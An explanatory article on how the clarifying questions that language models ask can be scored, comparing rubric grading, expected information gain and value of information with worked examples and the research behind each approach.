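# Measuring the quality of questions language models ask with information-theoretic criteria

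## What is a clarifying question, and how can one be scored?

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks to learn something missing from a request before it answers or acts. The idea is older than chat assistants. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) studied the questions people ask each other on technical forums and defined a clarification question as one that asks for information "currently missing from the given context". Assistants built on language models increasingly ask their users such questions, as Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is That Clear?* Because some of these questions waste the user's time, developers and researchers need a way to identify the helpful ones. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers one way, and decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers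 a closely related one.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to London on Friday. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a request like this to show how much people leave out: budget, departure times, tolerance for layovers. To keep the example small, suppose that only two flights have seats left, at the same price, and that one lands at nine in the morning and the other at eight in the evening. The assistant might ask any of these:

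- "Just to be sure I get this right, would you like me to find the flight that suits you best?"
- "Are you travelling for work or on holiday?"
- "Would you rather arrive in the morning or in the evening?"

The offer to find the best flight is polite and clear, but everyone will say yes to it. The question about work or holiday reveals a fact about the user, but the assistant would book the same one of these two flights whatever the answer. The answer to the question about arrival time determines which flight the assistant books.

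Researchers have graded the text of a question, computed how far its answer reduces uncertainty, and measured how the answer affects the result. A grader who looks only at the wording has little reason to mark down any of these questions. Scoring by how much the assistant learns gives the courteous offer no credit and the questions about purpose and arrival time equal credit. Only a score based on the booking itself separates those two.

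### What counts as a clarifying question

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests with an unclear goal from requests that lack details. A user who writes "Help me work on this text" might want a translation or a summary. "Recommend a laptop" has a clear goal but leaves out the budget and the intended use. The London request is also of this second kind.

Not every gap in a request warrants a question. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If a user wants a Valentine's card for a husband, the assistant should ask a question first, because a generic card would be of little use. When asked about popular colleges in Rochester, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite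 the user to say if they meant another Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", a name that teams in several leagues share, the assistant may ask which team, unless it already knows that the user follows San Francisco. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Clarifying questions also differ from requests for permission, and Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models separates the two. Claude needs approval before it uses certain tools, for instance to delete a file. When a task has several valid approaches, Claude calls a separate tool that shows the user one to four questions with two to four options each. For example, if a user wants help with the technology for a mobile app, Claude might ask which platforms the app should run on, or whether to write one version for all of them.

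Researchers who only want to know whether a model asked a question use a looser test. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) uses a language model to label each response and instructs it to count any request for clarification or more information, even a bare "Could you clarify?", and even if the response also contains an answer. This is a sensible way to count questions, but it doesn't measure their quality.

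### Grading the text

The oldest scoring method is to ask people who know the subject. Rao and Daumé give the example of a forum user who wants help with environment variables on the Ubuntu operating system. A helper could ask which version of Ubuntu the user has, who made the wifi card, or whether the machine has a particular combination of Ubuntu version, kernel and processor type. The version question is likely to be useful, and the user can probably answer it. The wifi card is unlikely to matter. The last question is relevant but so specific that the helper would learn little from a "no". To collect such judgements in bulk, Rao and Daumé hired ten people with experience of running Unix-based systems, showed them forum posts with ten candidate questions each, and asked them to pick the best question and mark any others that were acceptable.

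Those experts followed their own sense of what was useful, but other studies use a rubric, which is a written list of qualities against which a person or a model judge grades a question. A model judge is a language model instructed to grade text. *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026) uses a typical arrangement, in which one model asks the questions, another replies, and a third grades the dialogue with access to the fully specified version of the user's request. Its rubric covers relevance (whether the question addresses the actual source of the confusion), clarity and conciseness.

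A rubric can also cover a question's likely effect on the result. To find good clarifying questions for an experiment on everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or renting an apartment, Zheng and colleagues had a model write three candidates for each part of each decision. Two researchers then rated whether each candidate would bring out a preference that could affect that part. This comes close to measuring the effect on the result, but the researchers estimated the effect from reading the question, and nobody worked out what the assistant would have recommended under each answer.

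Grading the text has a large practical advantage because it requires nothing else. Nobody has to list what the user might have meant, and it works for a Valentine's card as well as for a flight. The danger is that a grader may mistake good wording for usefulness. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to keep model judges out of its core scoring, since a question can sound natural and helpful and still fail to separate the things the user might mean. The courteous offer to the London traveller is such a question, though a careful grader with a good rubric might well catch it.

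### Computing the reduction in uncertainty

To compute a question's value, a scorer must first specify what the asker (the model that asks the question) does not know. Each possibility is a hypothesis. The London traveller may be going for work or on holiday, and may want the morning or the evening flight, which makes four hypotheses. A belief is the set of probabilities that the asker, or a scorer on its behalf, assigns to the hypotheses. If there is no information to favour any of them, each gets 25%.

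The scorer uses Bayesian updating to revise the belief after each answer. It multiplies each hypothesis's old probability by how likely the user would be to give that answer if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the user says "morning", both evening hypotheses drop to zero and the two morning ones rise to 50% each.

Most real answers are less clear-cut. Suppose the user replies, "I'm not really a morning person", and travellers who want the evening flight are three times as likely to give this reply as travellers who want the morning one. The evening hypotheses then rise to 37.5% each and the morning ones fall to 12.5% each. The assistant has learned something, but not enough to justify buying a ticket.

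Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. Four equally likely intents have 2 bits, because two halvings reduce four to one. In general, N equally likely hypotheses have log2 N bits. Either answer to the question about arrival time halves the four hypotheses, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty, so the question yields 1 bit. The courteous offer yields 0 bits because a "yes" is equally likely under every hypothesis and so doesn't change the belief. The remark about not being a morning person leaves about 1.8 bits, a gain of roughly 0.2.

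When the hypotheses are equally likely, the best yes/no question rules out half of them. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) applies this to guessing games, where a question that rules out half of the remaining candidates is the most informative and one that rules out a single candidate, or none, has little value. Asking the traveller "Is this a work trip, and do you want the morning flight?" would identify the right hypothesis if the answer were "yes", but three times in four the answer would be "no", which would leave three hypotheses. Expected information gain, the formal version of this score, averages over the possible answers, weighted by their probability, before the user replies.

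The question about work or holiday shows the weakness of information gain. This question also halves the four hypotheses and yields 1 bit, because entropy depends only on the hypotheses' probabilities, not on what they are about. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object that information gain can score a question highly even when the answer has no bearing on the task.

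The problem comes partly from the choice of hypotheses. Had the scorer listed only "morning" and "evening", a question about the purpose of the trip would have scored zero, provided the purpose was unrelated to the arrival time. (If people on work trips mostly wanted the morning flight, asking about work would be an indirect way of asking about the morning.) Ta and colleagues limit the hypotheses in this way. For each ambiguous request, they list the candidate intents and the variables that distinguish them, such as gender when the request could refer to a male or a female contestant. A question that matches none of these variables leaves the belief unchanged. This works if someone can say beforehand which differences matter, which is much harder for an open-ended request.

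### Measuring the effect on the result

Alternatively, a question can be scored by what the assistant would do after each answer. The answers "work" and "holiday" lead to the same booking, but "morning" and "evening" lead to different ones, so without asking about the time, the assistant would have to guess and would book the wrong flight half the time. The expected improvement in the result from asking a question is called its value of information.

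This score also depends on the stakes, which entropy does not measure. An assistant may have the same uncertainty, in bits, when choosing between two animals in a guessing game as when choosing between two diagnoses for a patient. Dong and colleagues account for the stakes in their tasks by making a correct diagnosis count ten times as much as a correct animal.

Planning tasks show best why neither a question's wording nor the amount of information it yields is enough to score it. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispatcher who asks for today's delivery routes but forgets to mention that one driver must return by 10:00. If the assistant gives that driver a long route, the plan won't work. Tang and colleagues wrote tasks with hidden facts like this one and used a solver, a program that searches for the best plan under a set of constraints, to compute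 which facts change the best plan. They paired facts that change it with facts that only sound as if they should. In one task about door-to-door rides, vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only the first deadline changes the best plan. Someone who saw only the questions asking for these deadlines would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

The drawback is that the scorer must know much more. It needs the actions open to the assistant and some measure of how good each outcome is. A solver can supply both for delivery routes. For the Valentine's card, a person or a model would have to decide how much better one card is than another, so the score would again depend on judgement.

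### Simulated users

In most of this research, no real user is present to answer the model's questions, so a simulated user answers them instead. A simulated user is a language model that receives hidden facts or preferences and instructions to answer as a user would. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a study of software development, the simulator answers from a detailed list of requirements that people have checked. The paper cites scale, reproducibility and savings in time and effort as reasons for using a simulator. At least as important for scoring, the experimenter knows the simulated user's preferences, unlike a real user's, and can check exactly what a question uncovered.

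Simulated users follow rules about what they may reveal. Zhang and colleagues remove information from complete requests, so a request to summarise an article in five bullet points, with a focus on the economic implications, becomes "Help me work on this article". The simulated user knows the full request and reveals a missing piece only when a question matches it. In the tasks of Tang and colleagues, the person or model in the user's role answers only questions about a specific object, because otherwise "any other constraints?" would reveal every hidden fact at once. This rule makes sense for a test, but it also means that a broad question scores nothing, even if a helpful human might give it a long and useful reply.

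These simulators may not resemble people closely. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes them as excessively cooperative and too uniform in style. Some researchers therefore have the simulator play a character, such as a vague requester or someone who keeps changing their mind, and Tang and colleagues adjusted theirs to match recorded sessions with human participants.

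An assistant can also use simulation to score a question before asking it. It must predict the possible replies, and it can have a language model simulate what a user with each possible intent would say. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues keep this simulated user separate from the one who replies in their experiments. If the assistant could consult the second simulated user in advance, it would know its user better than any assistant does in practice.

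### What the scores are for

Some researchers, including Ta and colleagues and Tang and colleagues, use the scores to rank models. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use them while a system runs. The assistant drafts several questions, scores each one, and either asks the best or goes ahead without asking. A score can also be used as a reward in training. Zhang and colleagues reward a model for each missing piece of information that its question recovers, while *Asking What Matters* (2026) favours questions that have a high impact on the task and that the user can answer.

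The harm from a flawed score depends on how the score is used. A ranking can put the wrong model first. A running system that uses the score to choose questions can ask the London traveller about holidays, and a model trained on the score can learn to ask such questions regularly.

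## What do expected information gain and value of information measure?

Statisticians developed both scores, expected information gain (EIG) and value of information (VoI), in the 1950s and 1960s to help people choose between experiments. The same mathematics applies to questions, with the question as the experiment and the answer as its outcome.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's entropy to score experiments. He applied the score to problems where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, considered someone who must choose an action and could pay for more evidence first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues credit the value of information to Raiffa and Schlaifer and to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard.

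### Expected information gain

When some hypotheses are more likely than others, entropy is the average surprise. An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of surprise. That is 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads, 3.322 bits for an event with a 10% chance, and 0.152 bits for one with a 90% chance. If an assistant believes there is a 10% chance that a user cannot eat nuts, the entropy of that belief is 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152, or 0.469 bits.

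EIG is the entropy now minus the entropy the asker can expect to have after the answer:

EIG = H(hypothesis) − average H(hypothesis | answer)

H stands for entropy and the vertical bar for "given", and the average runs over the possible answers. A second formula starts from the answers and gives the same number:

EIG = H(answer) − average H(answer | hypothesis)

H(answer) is how unpredictable the reply is now. The average over the hypotheses is how unpredictable the reply would still be if the asker knew which hypothesis was true. So a question scores well when the asker cannot predict the reply but could if it knew the true hypothesis.

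*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of Twenty Questions about a famous person, using made-up but plausible numbers. The asker already knows that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. The reply to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is hard to predict, with an entropy of 0.89 bits. Knowing who the person is, such as Barack Obama or Hugh Laurie, would barely help predict it, since 0.88 bits would remain, so the EIG is 0.01 bits. For "Is this person European?" the entropy is 0.97 bits, and only 0.17 would remain once the person is known, so the EIG is 0.80 bits. "Was this person born in the 19th century?" has an EIG of roughly zero because the asker already knows the answer.

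The two formulas agree because of Bayes' rule. Take any one hypothesis and any one answer. Hearing the answer multiplies the probability of the hypothesis by some factor, and learning that the hypothesis is true would multiply the probability of the answer by the same factor:

p(hypothesis | answer) / p(hypothesis) = p(answer | hypothesis) / p(answer)

If we take the logarithm of each side and average it over all pairs of hypothesis and answer, weighting each pair by its probability, the left side becomes the formula about hypotheses and the right side becomes the formula about answers. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) write the EIG both ways in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. The EIG is the mutual information between hypothesis and answer. The formula about answers is often easier to compute, since a yes/no question has only two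 answers, while there may be thousands of hypotheses.

### Value of information

The formula for VoI uses the reward that each possible action would bring under each hypothesis:

VoI = average best expected reward after the answer − best expected reward now

Raiffa and Schlaifer call the calculation preposterior analysis, because it evaluates an experiment before anyone has run it. For each possible answer, the scorer updates the belief as if the user had given that answer, then finds the expected reward of the best action. It averages these rewards, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the expected reward of the best action without asking. The result can't be negative, because the asker can always ignore the answer and act as it would have without it.

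A question can be a bad idea because of its cost, so the asker should subtract that cost from the VoI and ask only if the result is positive. This requires the cost and the reward to be in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director who is considering a new drug and can use the number of patients cured to measure both the benefit of adopting it and the cost of further trials. For an annoyance with no market price, they suggest working out how much the decision maker would pay to avoid it. That is a reasonable way to price an unwanted question, though the amount will vary between users.

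Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count the user's effort in reading the question separately from the effort in writing the answer. They also define VoI slightly differently, as the expected reward of acting after the answer, without subtracting the value of acting now. Their assistant subtracts both kinds of effort from this figure and compares the result with the value of acting now, which leads to the same decision.

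### A worked example

An assistant is ordering a meal. The user is equally likely to want still or sparkling water, and a wrong guess results in a loss of 1. There is also a 10% chance that the user cannot eat nuts, which the assistant can include or leave out. The loss is 20 if the assistant includes nuts for a user who cannot eat them, and 3 if it leaves them out for a user who can.

If the assistant guesses the water, it will be wrong half the time, for an expected loss of 0.5. Including the nuts has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and leaving them out has an expected loss of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so without asking, it should include them. A truthful answer to either question would remove the corresponding loss.

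| | "Still or sparkling?" | "Can you eat nuts?" |
|---|---|---|
| EIG | 1 bit | 0.469 bits |
| Expected loss without asking | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expected loss after the answer | 0 | 0 |
| VoI | 0.5 | 2 |
| VoI minus a question cost of 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.4 |

An assistant that chose questions by EIG would ask about the water first. But the question about nuts has four times the VoI of the question about water, and it is the only one worth asking if each question carries a penalty of 0.6.

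The difference comes partly from the stakes, which entropy ignores, and partly from how close the decision is. Suppose the chance that the user cannot eat nuts were 50%. The entropy would be at its maximum of 1 bit, but the VoI would fall from 2 to 1.5, because the assistant would leave the nuts out anyway and would risk only a duller meal. The VoI is highest, at about 2.6, when the chance is 3 in 23 (about 13%), the point at which including the nuts and leaving them out have the same expected loss.

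A question is also worth less if the user can correct a mistake. If the user could swap the wrong water for the right one with a loss of 0.3, guessing would have an expected loss of only 0.15, and the question about water would be worth at most that much. The question about nuts would keep its value, because a correction doesn't help a user who has already eaten them. When users can correct the assistant, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include what it would learn from a correction in the value of acting now.

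### Information that changes nothing

Both scores are zero when the answer is independent of the hypothesis, like the "yes" to the polite offer of a flight. The question about work or holiday had positive EIG and zero VoI because it was about the wrong subject. A question about the right subject can also have positive EIG and zero VoI.

Suppose the assistant asks, "Have you eaten this dish before?" One in five users has, and all of them can eat nuts. A "yes" rules out a problem, while a "no" raises the chance of one from 10% to 12.5%. The question's expected information gain is about 0.034 bits. The assistant includes the nuts after either answer, because even 12.5% is below the 13% at which leaving them out becomes the better choice. The answer never changes the meal, so the question's value of information is zero.

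The reason is easier to see in a graph of the best action's expected loss against the chance that the user cannot eat nuts. The loss rises in a straight line from zero to a peak at 13%, where the best action changes, then falls in a straight line to zero at 100%. The answers to "Have you eaten this dish before?" move the belief to 0% or to 12.5%. Both points lie on the same straight stretch, so the expected loss after the answer equals the loss the assistant started with. An answer has value only if it can move the belief past the peak. But the graph of entropy curves everywhere, so any answer that moves the belief adds to the expected information gain.

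### When EIG is a value of information

The two scores are the same in one kind of task, where the assistant's action is to state its probabilities and its reward is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Before asking about water, it gives each kind 50% and earns log2(0.5), or −1. After the answer, it gives the correct kind 100% and earns 0. The question raises the reward by 1, which is its EIG in bits. The same calculation for the question about nuts gives 0.469.

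Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected reward. A blog post that shares the paper's title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, goes through the argument. It considers a scientist who must report a probability distribution over the hypotheses, and places two main conditions on the reward:

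- The scientist must do best by reporting her actual belief.
- The reward must depend only on the probability she gave to the hypothesis that turns out to be true, and not on how she spread the rest.

If the reward also varies smoothly with the reported probabilities, it must be a logarithm, apart from a scaling factor and a term that doesn't depend on the report. The expected improvement from an experiment is then proportional to its EIG.

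Requiring honesty is easy to defend, but the post concedes that the other condition is less obvious. For example, if the user wants sparkling water, it may matter a good deal whether the assistant's second guess was still water or a double espresso.

Bernardo wanted such a result because a scientist usually has no clear idea of the "utility of his results". EIG is then a sensible default, because it rewards an accurate belief without assuming any particular use for it. When an assistant is ordering a meal, the use of the answer is much clearer. Serving nuts to someone allergic to them is worse than serving the wrong water, and recognizing this doesn't require a perfect estimate of the losses.

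### Other rewards, other scores

Replacing the logarithm with a different reward produces a different score. Suppose the assistant must name one hypothesis and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It will name the most likely one, so a question's value is the expected increase in the probability of the most likely hypothesis, called probability gain. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, derives probability gain as the value of information in a classification problem, and *Changes in Utility as Information* obtains both it and the logarithmic score from one general definition.

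In the meal example, the question about water has a probability gain of 0.5 (from 50% to 100%), and the question about nuts has a gain of 0.1 (from 90% to 100%). Probability gain is a value of information in which all mistakes count equally, so it suits a guessing game much better than a meal, where some mistakes are worse than others.

Other scores apply when the unknowns are quantities, such as how much a user wants to spend and how long they are willing to wait. If the loss is the squared error of the assistant's estimate, Ginebra shows that the value of an experiment is the expected fall in variance, summed over the quantities and weighted as in the loss. A closely related aim in experimental design, minimising the average variance, is called A-optimality. D-optimality instead uses a determinant, and favours the experiment that most reduces the volume of the region where the unknowns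 plausibly lie. In the standard case, where beliefs are normally distributed and answers depend linearly on the unknowns with a fixed amount of noise, Bayesian D-optimality ranks experiments exactly as EIG does.

A-optimality and D-optimality can disagree because A-optimality depends on the units of measurement. If the designer switches from dollars to cents, the variance of the budget grows ten thousandfold, and A-optimality may then favour a question about money over one about time, while the ranking by D-optimality stays the same. Ginebra notes that designers have long accepted this dependence on units, and that it matters less when the quantities have a definite physical meaning. To use A-optimality for an assistant's questions, someone must decide how many dollars a minute is worth.

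### Questions that are better for every task

Sometimes a scorer can rank two questions without knowing the task. Suppose the assistant could ask either "Which of these do you avoid: nuts, shellfish, gluten?" or "Do you avoid any of these?" Anyone who knows the answer to the first question can work out the answer to the second, so the first is at least as good for any task, provided it is no more of a burden to ask.

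Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, made this idea precise. One experiment is "sufficient" for another if someone who has its outcome could simulate the other's outcome without knowing the truth, perhaps using a random device. Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is at least as good for every decision problem, meaning every set of possible actions and losses. He also proved the converse for two hypotheses. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to any finite number of hypotheses for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed the restriction on outcomes.

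Ginebra requires any measure of information to respect this ordering. EIG, VoI and probability gain all do, so they can only disagree about pairs of questions that Blackwell's ordering leaves unranked, which is most pairs. For example, nobody could imitate an answer about nuts from an answer about water, or the other way round, so the ordering does not rank those two questions. The theorem also implies that when neither question is sufficient for the other, each is better for some task. A higher EIG therefore does not prove that a question is better in general, and the scorer has to say what the information is for.

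### Noisy answers

So far the user has always answered correctly. Real users misread questions, forget things and press the wrong button. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, include such errors in a version of the game Battleship. A Captain asks yes/no questions about ships hidden on a grid, and a Spotter, who can see the whole board, answers them. If the Spotter gives the wrong answer with probability ε, and the true answer is "yes" with probability p, then:

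EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

This is the earlier formula about answers, in which the first term is the entropy of the reply the Captain will hear and the second is the part of that entropy due to the Spotter's mistakes. If the Spotter makes no mistakes, a question that splits the possibilities evenly yields 1 bit. If the Spotter is wrong 10% of the time, the Captain is still equally likely to hear either reply, but 0.469 bits of the entropy are noise, so the question yields 0.531 bits. Human Spotters in the experiment were right 92.5% of the time, which would limit a perfect question to about 0.62 bits if their errors were spread evenly.

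In the meal example, a 10% error rate affects the scores quite differently:

| "Can you eat nuts?" | Correct answers | Wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| EIG | 0.469 bits | 0.211 bits |
| Probability gain | 0.1 | 0 |
| VoI | 2 | 1.53 |

The EIG falls by more than half and the VoI by less than a quarter. To see why, consider what happens when the user replies "No, I can't." This happens 18% of the time. Half of these replies come from the 10% of users who really can't eat nuts and half from mistakes by the other 90%, so the chance of a problem rises from 10% to 50%. The assistant is now more uncertain than before it asked: entropy has risen from 0.469 bits to 1 bit, and the realised information gain is negative. (The expected gain is still positive, because the commoner reply, "Yes, I can", lowers the chance of a problem to about 1%.)

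Yet the question's whole value comes from the "no". After a "no", the assistant leaves the nuts out, which has an expected loss of 1.5, compared with 10 if it included them. This saves 8.5, and a "no" comes 18% of the time, so the VoI is 0.18 × 8.5 = 1.53. Probability gain is zero, because the answer never improves the assistant's best guess about the user. After a "yes", the most likely hypothesis is that the user can eat nuts, and after a "no", the two hypotheses are tied.

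### Questions that matter only together

The formulas above score one question at a time, as if the asker will act as soon as it has the answer. These scores are wrong when two facts matter only in combination.

Suppose the restaurant has a special that contains both shellfish and egg, and the user has an independent 50% chance of being able to eat each. The special is worth 4 more than the ordinary dish if the user can eat both, and 6 less if not. Without asking, the assistant orders the ordinary dish, because the special has only a 25% chance of suiting the user. Learning that shellfish is fine raises that chance to 50%, but the special is still worth 1 less on average than the ordinary dish, so the order stays the same. Asking about shellfish alone therefore has a VoI of zero, as does asking about egg alone. But an assistant that knows both answers can order the special whenever it suits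 the user, which gains 4 a quarter of the time, or 1 on average. If each question reduced the gain by 0.3, and the assistant asked the second only after a favourable answer to the first, the average reduction would be 0.45. The plan would still gain 0.55 on average, but an assistant that scored each question separately would ask neither.

EIG does better here, because the question about shellfish yields 0.311 bits about whether the user can eat the special, so an assistant that chose by EIG would ask it. But EIG can also give a score of zero to a question that is useful only in combination with another. Suppose two diners are each equally likely to want red or white wine, and an assistant only needs to know whether they want the same colour. One diner's answer leaves the chance at 50%, a gain of zero bits, while the two answers together show whether the colours match, a gain of 1 bit. Ginebra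 gives a similar case from experimental design. An experiment with too few observations to estimate all the unknowns scores zero on the determinant used in D-optimality, but several such experiments together can score above zero.

In principle, the remedy is to score whole plans, including what the asker would ask next after each answer, but the number of plans grows quickly. Ten candidate questions with two possible answers each already give 8,000 sequences of three questions and answers. Grand and colleagues point out that such planning is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient general method is known and few researchers expect one. Their Captain picks the question with the highest EIG, then compares the chance of hitting a ship now with the chance of hitting one after the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also look one question ahead.

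In practice, an asker recomputes the scores after every answer, as the system of Choudhury and colleagues does. This prevents it from asking for something it already knows, but doesn't make it plan ahead. Hartmann and colleagues describe systems that choose questions by EIG during a conversation as "typically myopic". In training, they reward a model both for the EIG of its next question and for finding the answer within three turns, so a question can also earn credit for helping the model find the answer later.

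## How are the scores estimated when questions and answers are free text?

The formulas for EIG and VoI need a set of hypotheses, a probability for each one, and the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. Ordinary conversation provides none of these. When a user writes "Recommend some coffee shops", the assistant has no list of what they might want and no probabilities for the items on it. Researchers have handled this in several ways. They call most of the resulting scores "information gain", but the scores don't all measure the same thing.

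### Listing every possibility

The easiest way to estimate the scores is to choose a task whose hypotheses can all be listed. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) uses a guessing game about the world's 40 most populous cities. One model asks yes/no questions, a second is given the city and answers them, and a third, the pruner, deletes the cities that each answer rules out. All the remaining cities count as equally likely, so the uncertainty starts at log2 40, or 5.32 bits. If the answer to "Is it in Asia?" is "no" and 16 cities remain, the uncertainty falls to 4 bits and the question scores 1.32 bits.

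The pruner in this experiment was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model that may delete the right city by mistake. The procedure wouldn't restore the city, and the error wouldn't show in the score, because the list would keep shrinking and the entropy falling.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) handles such mistakes by lowering candidates' probabilities instead of deleting candidates. For each question, an examiner labels every candidate "yes", "no" or "pass". The scorer then multiplies a candidate's probability by 0.98 if its label matches the answer, by 0.5 if the label is "pass", and by 0.02 otherwise. One wrong label makes the true candidate 49 times less likely relative to a rival whose label matches the answer, but a later answer that fits the true candidate and not the rival restores their earlier ratio.

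### Expected and realised gain

The score in the city game is the realised information gain, computed after the answer, so it depends partly on luck. As a first question, "Is it Tokyo?" scores 5.32 bits if the city is Tokyo and 0.04 bits if not. Its expected gain is only 0.17 bits. A question that splits the list in half always yields 1 bit, so a lucky guess can score more than five times as much as a much better question.

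Adding up the scores over a game doesn't solve this. If the asker finds the city and the pruner makes no mistakes, the total is 5.32 bits whatever the questions were. The average gain per question is then 5.32 divided by the number of questions, so it depends only on the length of the game. Averaging over many targets works better. Pedrozo and colleagues use each of the 40 cities as the target equally often, and the average realised gain of a given first question over all of them equals its EIG.

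When a question is about a real event, only the effect of the actual answer can be observed. *CruxBench* (2026) asks models for "cruxes", yes/no questions about nearer events that should shift the forecast of a more distant one. The data include what forecasters believed before and after each crux resolved, but not what they would have believed if it had resolved the other way. The benchmark therefore has to judge a model from many cruxes.

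There are also two ways to measure a realised gain. One is the drop in entropy. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the belief has moved. For each hypothesis, the scorer multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old, then adds up the results. The two measures can differ a lot for a single answer, as they do in the earlier example of a user who has a 10% chance of being unable to eat nuts and answers wrongly 10% of the time:

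| Reply to "Can you eat nuts?" | Chance of this reply | Drop in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, I can't" | 18% | −0.53 bits | 0.74 bits |
| "Yes, I can" | 82% | 0.37 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Average | | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |

Both measures average to the EIG. But the answer "no", the only reply that changes the meal, scores negative on one measure and high on the other. Anyone who reports gains for individual answers should say which measure they used.

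### Sampling hypotheses from a model

When nobody can list every hypothesis, a language model can suggest some. BED-LLM, the system of Choudhury and colleagues, repeats these steps on every turn of Twenty Questions:

1. The model writes a varied list of candidates that fit the conversation so far. It writes them all in one go, because separate draws would mostly repeat a few famous names.
2. The system checks each candidate against every earlier question. If the model thinks the recorded answer would have had less than a 20% chance for that candidate, the system drops it. Candidates from the previous turn stay if they fit the latest answer. The system aims for at least 15 candidates and tries up to three times to find them.
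3. Every remaining candidate gets the same probability.
4. The model proposes 15 questions, with instructions to divide the candidates roughly evenly.
5. For each question and each candidate, the system reads off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. It uses these to compute the question's EIG.
6. The system asks the question with the highest EIG and adds the reply to the conversation.

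Suppose four people are left: Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie and Banksy. For "Is this person European?", the model might give "yes" a 2% chance for Obama and Irwin and a 98% chance for Laurie and Banksy. The average is 50%, so the reply has an entropy of 1 bit. If the asker knew the person, only about 0.14 bits of entropy would remain, so the EIG is 0.86 bits. For the earlier question about thrash metal and death metal, the model might give "yes" a 50% chance for all four, so knowing the person wouldn't help predict the reply and the EIG is zero.

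Several earlier systems used only the entropy of the reply, which amounts to assuming that each hypothesis determines the answer. In Choudhury and colleagues' illustration, such a system would have chosen the question about metal (entropy 0.89 bits) over "Is this person an artist?" (0.56 bits), even though the EIG of the artist question is 15 times as high. The full EIG uses the same model probabilities and takes no longer to compute, so there is little reason to use entropy alone.

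These answers come from fixed sets, so they are not really free text. In Twenty Questions the replies are "yes" or "no", and when Choudhury and colleagues ask about taste in films, the user picks one of five lettered options, the last of which is "none of the above". Dong and colleagues also restrict their assistant to questions with a fixed set of answers. This makes the sum over answers easy to compute, but the system never scores an open question such as "What do you usually enjoy?"

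Treating the remaining candidates as equally likely is also a simplification. Suppose the model assigns each of three recorded answers a 25% probability if one candidate is correct and a 99% probability if another is. Both candidates pass the filter and count equally, though Bayes' rule would make the second about 62 times as likely as the first.

A small sample of hypotheses seems to be enough for choosing a question. In one game with GPT-4o-mini, five questions ranked the same with 10 hypotheses as with 85. But the sample may not contain the right answer. Its entropy is also a poor guide to how close the asker is to the answer, because fifteen equally likely names have an entropy of 3.9 bits however many people the user might be thinking of.

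### Why the order of sampling matters

BED-LLM picks a hypothesis first and then predicts the answer. A system could also predict the answer first and then ask the model which hypotheses fit it. In probability theory, both orders give the same joint distribution, which is the probability of every pair of hypothesis and answer. But a language model produces each probability in response to a separate prompt, so the two orders may give different results.

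Take the question "Are you travelling for work?" and a traveller who may want a morning or an evening flight. Suppose we prompt a model in both orders and get these made-up but plausible numbers:

- **Hypothesis first.** Half of travellers want the morning flight. Of these, 80% are travelling for work, compared with 40% of those who want the evening flight.
- **Answer first.** Half of travellers are travelling for work. Of these, 90% want the morning flight, compared with 30% of those on holiday.

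Each set of numbers is reasonable, but they contradict each other. The first implies that 60% of travellers are on work trips, and the second implies 50%. The question's EIG is 0.12 bits using the first set and 0.30 bits using the second, so the same model gives the same question two quite different scores.

Choudhury and colleagues argue that whether to start with the hypothesis or the answer should depend on where the model can express its uncertainty as probabilities. Starting with the hypothesis requires the entropy of the answers, which is easy to compute for "yes" and "no". Starting with the answer requires the entropy of the hypotheses, which means little if each hypothesis is a paragraph about someone's taste in films, because the same taste can be worded in countless ways. Starting with the answer may be better when the hypotheses are few and the answers are long.

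Sometimes the scorer can avoid the problem by redefining the hypothesis. If a user wants a piece of code, Choudhury and colleagues suggest treating the code's output as the unknown, since many different programs can produce the same output.

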